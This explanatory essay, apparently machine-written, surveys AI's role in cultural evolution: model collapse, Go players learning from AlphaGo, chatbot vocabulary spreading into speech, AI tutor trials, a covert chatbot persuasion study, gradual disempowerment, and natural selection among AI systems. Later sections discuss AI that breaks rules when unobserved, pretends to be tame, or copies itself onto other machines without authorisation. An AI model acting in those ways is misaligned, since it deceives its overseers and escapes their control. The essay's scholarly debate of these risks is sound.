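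AI worked more independently on 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no choices, and solving it means finding out whether any set of choices satisfies them all. Trying every combination of *n* choices takes 2*ⁿ* steps, so each additional choice doubles the work. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method must multiply the work by some fixed factor greater than one for each choice. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the average factor per choice shrinks towards one. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input.

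Nobody helped during the search, but people had defined 3-SAT, formulated the hypothesis and written the papers from which such models learn. A human computer scientist who found the method would also have relied on earlier work. Cumulative culture consists of building on other people's work, so AI's reliance on human literature does not show that it cannot take part in that culture.

OpenAI's AI refuted the same hypothesis that month. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that near-simultaneous discoveries happen because a shared culture guides people who work separately towards the same ideas. Models trained on much the same literature may converge for this reason, although both companies may simply have built capable enough models at about the same time.

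These results refute the claim that large models are terrible at finding anything new, at least in mathematics. They conflict less with the broader cultural-technology view. Farrell and colleagues expected large models to reveal connections across human knowledge that no individual could see, and the Riemann proof links ideas from distant parts of number theory. People also posed both problems long before AI solved them, so neither result is evidence that AI can decide which questions are worth asking.

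James Evans, one of the four researchers who proposed the cultural-technology view in 2025, has since broadened it. He and his co-authors still describe AI as a cultural technology, but also as a new actor that rewrites the culture it draws on.

### Learning from their own output

If AI is to build up a culture without people, later models will have to learn from what earlier ones produced. Language models can deteriorate when trained this way, a process called model collapse. Suppose a rare word appears on average once in the text that a model generates to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word does not appear at all, in which case the successor cannot learn it or pass it on. If each model learns only from the one before and uses words as often as they appeared in its training text, the chance that the word has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations.

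In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. Later models lost rare material and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original text greatly reduced the damage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models did not collapse if developers added the new text to the original instead of replacing it. Developers can therefore avoid the worst of this damage by keeping the original human text.

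*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) relates this to research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the one before. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed mathematically that such chains can drift towards the learners' own biases, whatever the first learner knew. AI models with the same biases could all drift in the same direction.

Skill libraries can also lose variety. In *Skill1* (2026), agents not trained to select and write skills came to rely on a few popular, similar ones. Agents with this training frequently used nearly twice as many skills, which covered a wider range of strategies.

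Collapse is a danger mainly when nothing separates good output from bad. AlphaZero could safely learn from its own games because every game had a result. The proof checker Lean rejects a false proof whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model can also learn safely from proofs that pass. No such check exists for a history of the French Revolution or advice on raising children. Models that learned these subjects from each other could drift for generations unless people who knew better corrected them.

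## Evidence on AI's part in human culture

The people who would have to correct such models already read a good deal of text that AI helped to write. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) collect several estimates in *Technohybridism*. Language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and by late 2024 AI had helped to write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% of the text in corporate ones. These estimates do not measure whether AI has changed what readers know or do.

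In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues proposed studying that question through the three processes of cultural evolution. AI can create new forms (variation), pass on what people already know (transmission), and influence which forms spread (selection). Earlier shifts in European culture could come through any one of these. Gunpowder from China gave armies a new way to fight, and the printing press changed how knowledge travelled. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that AI is changing all three at once. They offer many of the likely effects as "tentative conjectures", some of which researchers have since tested.

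People gain from AI if they learn a skill from it that they can still use without it. If they can do the task only with AI, they depend on it. They lose influence if AI shapes what they say or believe without their choosing it. The same study can show more than one of these effects.

### New strategies that people learn from AI

The best real example of variation comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. One of its moves was so unusual that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

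Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined how professional players responded, using 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have made. The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

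Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier, and doing so became less risky. Before AlphaGo, the first move that departed from all previously recorded games lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1 points.

Memorising the programs' moves could account for some of this improvement, but not all of it. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier game in the data.

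The comparison of professional Go play before and after 2016 is good evidence that people gained, although it has no control group of professionals who never encountered the programs. It is weaker evidence that people can keep up with them. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a superhuman level in three days by playing 4.9 million games against itself, without studying any human games. Professionals now play better than their predecessors, but still worse than the programs.

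In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would keep an AI's discovery after the AI was gone. They put 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, a machine-learning program took three of the eight places in the first generation. All other players were human.

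Each player made ten moves through a network of points, along links worth between −50 and +400 points. Someone who always took the best link in sight could collect 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. The links worth 400 lay beyond three links worth −50 points each. A player who accepted those losses could finish with 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points. People tend to avoid losses, so Brinkmann and colleagues expected few to find this strategy. The program found it by practising on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while the people in the first generation had time for six networks.

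Players in later generations each chose one of five candidates from the previous generation to learn from. They saw the candidates' average scores but not which ones were programs. They watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the task alone. Nobody met the same network twice, so players had to learn a general strategy rather than memorise a route.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In 9 of the 15 populations that began with programs, some people used it in every later generation, while the other six populations learned it and then lost it. Between 30% and 50% of the learners in the populations with programs described the strategy in writing, which means many of them understood what they were doing.

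People therefore gained an ability that remained after the AI was gone, but it weakened as they passed it on. The first generation of learners scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in the all-human populations, and the last generation scored about 229 points more. More than two fifths of the advantage disappeared over three handovers. Henrich's model predicts this kind of loss when only a few people share a skill.

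Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a discovery must meet three conditions to change human culture for good:

- It must be hard enough that people would rarely find it themselves.
- People must be able to learn it and pass it on.
- Its advantage must be clear enough for learners to notice.

These conditions are quite restrictive. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help but could not learn those that required a long and exact series of moves. In computer simulations, a good strategy died out if it was hard to pass on, or if luck affected scores so much that learners could not tell who was doing well. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people in an earlier experiment, from 2022, copied a superior strategy from an AI, but later learners did not take it up.

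AlphaFold does not meet the second condition. Biologists use its predictions of protein structure but have not learned from it how to make such predictions themselves. They depend on the program and would lose the new ability without it.

The experiment also shows people losing influence. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose to learn from a program. By the last generation, everyone's chain of teachers led back to a program, and none led back to the 75 people who had started alongside the programs. That did no harm in a game where the programs' strategy was better and the score was the only goal. The experiment doesn't show whether people would abandon human teachers as quickly in medicine or politics, where no such score is available.

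### Words that people pick up from chatbots

People can also pick up AI's habits without deciding to. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" unusually often. These words soon became more common in scientific writing, but authors may have pasted them in. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines their use in unscripted speech, where pasting is impossible. Its latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026.

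The researchers estimated how often people would have used each word if ChatGPT had not been released, by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcasts than this estimate predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

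An experiment with 496 people showed how a chatbot's word choices could carry over into human speech. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

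This loss of influence has been measured, but it concerns something trivial. People also copy words from each other without noticing, and to a similar degree. But hundreds of millions of people use the same few AI models, so one model's wording can spread much further than one person's.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have started to avoid it. OpenAI had also changed its models to use the word less, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from people choosing to avoid it. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, remained more common than before.

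Yakura and colleagues ask whether ways of thinking might spread through the same channel. Their data cover vocabulary in English-language podcasts and one short experiment, so the question remains open.

### What students learn from AI tutors

If AI could teach people faster, they would have a better chance of keeping up with it. Two randomised trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in schools, with very different results. The effects below are in standard deviations:

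| Setting | How students used the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in Sierra Leone | Teachers planned and led the sessions for eight weeks | +0.26 in mathematics tests |
| Middle schools in Tennessee | Students could ask it for help during remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 in mathematics over a school year |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers set the aims of each lesson and wrote the opening questions. Students then worked in pairs with Google's Gemini, and the class discussed what they had found. Students gained enough to move someone from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile.

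Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries. The comparison implies that a normal year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, which partly explains why the gain from eight weeks looks so large. The size of the gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the mathematics tests.

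The benefits were also uneven. A student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a student who started one below it gained about 0.06. Butler's worry that people share their mechanical limbs unequally applies here, because a tutor like this could help a country catch up while its weaker students fell further behind their classmates.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee schools for two years. The students used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches them without giving away answers. According to the paper, they gained about as much as students do from Khan Academy without AI. They seldom used the tutor, and rarely discussed mathematics with it when they did. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student, but that "most students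 don't use it that way". Because the students used the tutor so little, the trial shows little gain from it and little sign of dependence on it.

Teachers can also build AI tools for their own classes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers three semesters and 7,200 students whose instructors did this. The students learned more than others but were no more engaged or satisfied.

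The results may therefore depend on whether a teacher adapts the AI to the class, as in Sierra Leone. None of these trials tested that explanation directly, and a teacher may not always be necessary. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors planned the lessons and set the practice problems themselves, and their students gained as much as those with human tutors.

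These results give the culture reply some support. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, and it can provide tablets much sooner than it can train enough teachers. But people still have to absorb better lessons at a human pace. The trials show that AI can sometimes produce a one-time improvement in learning, but not that human learning speeds up year after year as AI does.

### Which ideas reach people

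People can learn only from what they come across, and AI has influenced that for years through recommender systems, which choose the posts, songs or products a website shows each user. If two customers have bought the same films and albums, for example, the system may suggest to one a book that the other bought. Brinkmann and colleagues describe evidence that when Twitter (now X) suggested whom to follow, the users who were already most popular benefited most.

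Users influence these systems in return, because the systems learn from users' clicks. But clicks are a poor guide to what people value. A system built to maximise clicks may favour angry posts, which gives people who want an audience a reason to write more of them. The company that chooses what the system maximises can therefore affect what people produce as well as what they see.

It is much less clear whether this makes culture as a whole less varied. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call AI "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture", but list its effect on cultural diversity among the open questions.

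Chatbots filter more heavily than most recommender systems. A search engine lists many pages on how to write a wedding speech, whereas a chatbot usually writes one speech. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe several experiments on how this affects variety. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers could get ideas from AI, but those stories were also more alike. Anderson and colleagues found the same year that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that differed less from person to person. In a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more Western in style.

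Each writer in the first experiment benefited, but their work as a group became less varied. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups had a similar problem. Novelists may also stop exploring alternatives if they all ask the same few models for plots. But most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they cannot show whether a country's literature or science is becoming more uniform.

AI led Go players to play more new moves, but this does not necessarily contradict these findings. Shin and colleagues compared players' moves with past play, and did not test whether today's players resemble each other more. AI may also add more variety in areas like Go, where it can test its own ideas.

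### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could also use a chatbot to promote particular opinions. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once, but they might not notice a subtler attempt.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such an attempt on 3,160 American voters. Participants first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their own view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a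 chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

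One reason was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Its remarks were also brief. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the covert arguments, the effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation.

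The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation but often long after the last covert remark. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert remark within the previous day, the covert effect was nearly three times as large as in the whole group, but still under a third of the open effect. The earlier trials in which AI out-argued expert debaters also measured opinions after people had agreed to a conversation, so they show what AI can do once it has someone's attention.

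The covert version was also less attractive commercially, because its users rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to change many minds, which would make the attempt easier to detect. They also suggest that outsiders could audit chatbots by checking whether their answers to the same questions become more political.

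In this trial, people largely kept control of their opinions. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few people have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier than in real life. But persuasion was also made harder because the chatbot was told to be restrained and had not been trained specifically to persuade, and because participants knew they were in a study.

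The result could change if people consult chatbots about politics more often. In the last week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. The trial also doesn't cover unintended influence. A chatbot can bring up basic income only when the subject fits, but every reply involves a choice of words, and almost nobody in Yakura and colleagues' experiment noticed that they were copying the words.

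## Whether culture would still serve people if AI carried it

The culture reply assumes that people benefit when culture adapts quickly. Usually they have, but until now every recipe, company and law has also needed people to keep it going. Moravec expected machines to end culture's dependence on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence is much of the reason culture has served people. If they are right, culture could keep pace with AI while benefiting people less and less.

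### Why institutions have served people

People influence large institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence in a less visible way, because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. A café serves coffee that people like because its customers can go elsewhere, and the customers have money because other businesses need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output. About 60% of output pays for labour, a share that has hardly changed in a century. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would stop reaching workers, and the café would have fewer customers to please.

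Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator therefore has a reason to pay for schools, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This doesn't always happen, since Norway has remained a democracy with a great deal of oil money. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, whereas a state that used AI for these jobs would not.

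Beliefs, customs and art have depended on people to remember them and pass them on. A good bread recipe spreads because it feeds the people who use it. A harmful belief can also spread, by exploiting fear or vanity, but if it ruins the community that holds it, it usually disappears too. Kulveit and colleagues call this a guardrail, though an imperfect one. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology however much it harmed people, because it would no longer depend on people to pass it on.

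The guardrail has often worked too late. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of Nazism, which spread through propaganda and war and led to the deaths of millions of Germans, the people it claimed to favour. Robin Hanson thinks the guardrail is also getting weaker. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise his essays of 2023 and 2024, cultures now get less of the feedback that used to eliminate harmful customs. They may therefore drift into forms that eventually do catastrophic harm, though not necessarily enough to end humanity. A rich country can survive a harmful custom for generations, whereas a village that stopped storing grain might starve after one bad harvest.

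Hanson's argument does not depend on AI. If he is right, keeping people in charge of culture does not guarantee that it serves them, and an AI-run culture should be compared with the flawed one people already have.

### How losses in one system could spread to others

Suppose AI replaces most of a country's accountants. This can happen without any firm wishing them harm, because firms that keep their accountants have higher costs than rivals that don't. The accountants lose their salaries and, with them, most of their influence as customers. They also lose the ability to strike.

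The government loses the accountants' income tax. It makes up the difference by taxing AI companies, and it supports the former accountants with a monthly payment. It now needs the companies more than it needs the accountants, who depend on the government for their income.

Culture then adjusts. The companies pay for campaigns that present the change as progress, and the former accountants get much of their news and companionship from chatbots. Students stop training as accountants, so fewer people can tell whether the AI keeps honest books. By the time AI can replace lawyers, the companies have more money to lobby with and the public is more used to AI replacing workers.

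The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, the monthly payment protects people's income but gives the state power over them. If the state also regulates what AI tells people, it gains power over what they hear. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would help only if AI had not already distorted what they want the state to do.

People might remain comfortable through all of this. Kulveit and colleagues compare their milder scenario to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live. Even this milder scenario would count as supersession. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

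Economic power has spread in this way before. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes to smoking. But the case also supports the other side, because researchers established that smoking kills, and many governments restricted it while the industry was still rich.

The argument depends heavily on competition. Firms and governments hand over decisions to AI because they fear losing to rivals that do so, and a rule that bound all of them would remove much of the pressure. The argument also depends on AI replacing most human work, which has not happened. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, share the worry about disempowerment but write that it is still unclear whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

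Rising wages would not settle whether culture still serves people. In a simplified model based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it can do them all. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also list basic unanswered questions, including how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and whether there is a point after which people cannot regain that influence.

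### Whether people would notice

The accountants' troubles began with their jobs. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that culture is the more dangerous place to start and calls it the "entry point" of the process. People know when they have lost a job, but if AI gradually changes what they want, they may notice only that their tastes and opinions are different. They will then vote and shop accordingly.

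Memetic capture is a process in which AI takes over from people the work of producing, selecting, passing on and disputing ideas. In the end, culture mainly stops serving human flourishing or responding to what people want, and people can no longer recognise that this has happened. Sahoo describes three ways for AI to displace people:

- It makes the songs, stories and articles.
- It chooses which of them people see.
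- It becomes the friend, therapist or debating partner with whom people work out what they believe.

Sahoo considers the last of these the most profound, because people form many of their values in conversation.

The last part of the definition makes memetic capture hard to test. People who say they are happy with their culture may be right, or they may be unable to see what they have lost. Experience with chatbots so far is mixed, since people copied a chatbot's words without noticing, but Grok's users noticed its political insertions at once.

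The claim that culture comes first is also poorly supported. Sahoo writes that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites only works from 2014, which cannot document the decade that followed. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, culture, the economy and the state can weaken one another, which fits cases that begin with either lost jobs or changed opinions.

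Sahoo proposes an index to measure the loss. One part of it divides the time people spend socialising with each other by all their socialising time, including time with AI. Someone who talks to friends for three hours and to a chatbot for one would score 0.75. But a lonely person who sees a friend for an hour a day, and then starts talking to a chatbot for another hour, would fall from 1 to 0.5 without losing any human company. A better index would track whether people spend fewer hours with each other.

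Competition makes this problem harder to solve too. A country with strict rules on AI-made culture might put its own companies at a disadvantage while foreign material kept arriving online. Sahoo therefore proposes an international body through which countries would recognise each other's standards.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks is more pessimistic about the AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection will act on them because it needs only what cultural evolution needs: variation, inheritance and some variants spreading more than others. Companies already adapt AI to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works best.

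He expects this to favour selfish AI, meaning AI that behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. If it earns more, other companies will copy it.

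The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that Hendrycks offered no formal model. Cowen argued that people recommend and copy the AI systems that please them, and that few employers want a ruthless assistant. He added that employers could design incentives for AI, as they do for human employees.

A small calculation shows what such a model would depend on. Suppose ruthless agents leave 10% more copies in each round than law-abiding ones. If they start as 1% of all agents, they will make up half after about 48 rounds, or four years at one round a month. Now suppose people find and delete a share *d* of the ruthless agents in every round. These agents gain ground only if

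1.1 × (1 − *d*) > 1.

Deleting more than one in eleven is therefore enough to make them decline. Faster generations would speed up whichever outcome selection favours, but would not change that outcome.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare this kind of control to dog breeding. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet many breeds are meek because breeders did not let aggressive animals reproduce. AI is domesticated in the same sense as long as people decide which systems to build, copy and release. Domestication does not make AI safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, much as some people breed fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it went feral, copying itself without supervision and competing for computing power.

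A clever AI might pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need selfish aims before it had any reason to pretend, so pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to the claim that natural selection makes AI selfish, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out an AI that acquires such aims in some other way.

In *Evolvable AI*, two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not, but they are less confident about the breeders. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an AI fails once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding no failures.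 In a billion tasks of actual use, the same AI would fail about a thousand times.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines without authorisation. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution, but say it could let evolution begin outside human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry replies that AI is further from that point than they suggest. The distance is hard to judge because no measurable threshold separates breeding from an ecosystem, as Rana and Singh point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026).

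Hendrycks accepts that his argument depends on competition, and that "unprecedented" global coordination could prevent it. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about whether developers under pressure from rivals would keep removing dangerous but profitable systems.

### People and AI as one evolutionary unit

People and AI might also merge instead of competing. More than a billion years ago, two microbes joined to form the kind of cell from which all animals and plants descend. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think humans could similarly become components of a larger entity that AI coordinates.

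Using AI every day is not enough for this. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that the combination of person and AI would have to reproduce as a unit, vary from one case to the next and pass on its traits. He considers three possible routes:

| Route | How AI continues | Whether the combination reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that shape people's lives | Developers update it | No |
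| AI systems that copy themselves and vary | It has its own descendants | Yes, if people and AI become reliably joined |
| AI that parents pass to their children | Each child receives a version of the parents' AI | Yes |

Today's chatbots fit the first route. The third needs no implant or change to human genes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that copying the algorithms from parents' devices to their children's would be enough to make AI heritable. If some families' AI systems led to more surviving children than others, natural selection could act on the family and its AI together.

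Businesses could reproduce faster than people, since opening a new branch does not take twenty years. Firms compete, but they do not normally produce new firms that closely resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a firm's routines, training and decisions were all part of an AI system. The system could be copied to another city, where it would recruit new people and start a similar firm. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that spread best, even if others were better to work for.

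Merging might solve the problem of speed, because the combination could adapt as quickly as its AI. But the parts of a new evolutionary individual have always lost much of their independence. Of the two ancient microbes that merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondrion, and that having created AI would not protect them.

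Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and no human–AI combination yet meets his conditions. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that an evolutionary unit need not have a single mind, and that dependence alone does not show who is in control. A diver depends completely on an air tank but still chooses where to swim. Merging with AI would therefore supersede humans only if the AI also took over their choices.

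### What people could keep

People have sources of influence besides their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in democracies take great care not to offend them, because they vote. This is perhaps the best evidence against the idea that institutions serve only the people they need. The evidence is limited, because working people still pay for and staff those governments, and most workers expect to retire one day. No country has been in a position where hardly anyone worked, so we don't know whether votes would give people as much influence there.

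People could also own the AI, through shares, pension funds or a public fund that pays every citizen a dividend. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people wealthy, but cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrialists despite starting from a strong position. The comparison is weaker for people who own the AI, because most landowners did not own the factories that were the new source of wealth. It applies better to the many people who own no shares. Even shareholders have little control if they cannot judge what the company's AI is doing.

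Taxes could spread the gains more widely. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge of, for example, 10% on what people spend on using AI models. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, even if the company is based elsewhere. Such a tax could make governments as independent of their citizens' work as oil revenue does. But the proposal would tax only final consumers, not businesses that use AI to make something else, so the government would still need people to have money to spend. That would give it a reason to look after them.

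Companies have their own reasons to keep AI under control. A bank will not buy an agent that moves money without permission, and a developer whose systems ignore instructions will lose customers and face lawsuits. This is a strong reply to Hendrycks because it means competition can favour obedient AI. Müller and colleagues warn that control can make AI less useful. Buyers may accept less useful AI where mistakes would harm them, as in banking, but are less likely to where the harm falls on other people.

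The same reply is weaker against gradual disempowerment. The AI that replaced the accountants may have followed every instruction it received. Each company can control its own AI perfectly while people as a whole lose influence over what companies do.

AI could help with that problem by making it easier for people to act together. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent a person's interests, as well as better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Ten thousand tenants could each tell a delegate what rent and repairs they would accept, and the delegates could agree on a joint offer to the landlord the same day. Governments might use similar tools to find terms for an AI treaty that they could all accept. The argument from competition, in all its versions, assumes that rivals cannot agree to hold back, so easier and faster agreement would weaken it.

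People would still need to check that the delegates argue for what they were told to, and the company that supplies these tools might have its own interests. The tools also cannot create bargaining power. The landlord negotiates because the tenants can withhold their rent, and would have much less reason to negotiate if AI businesses were waiting to rent the building.
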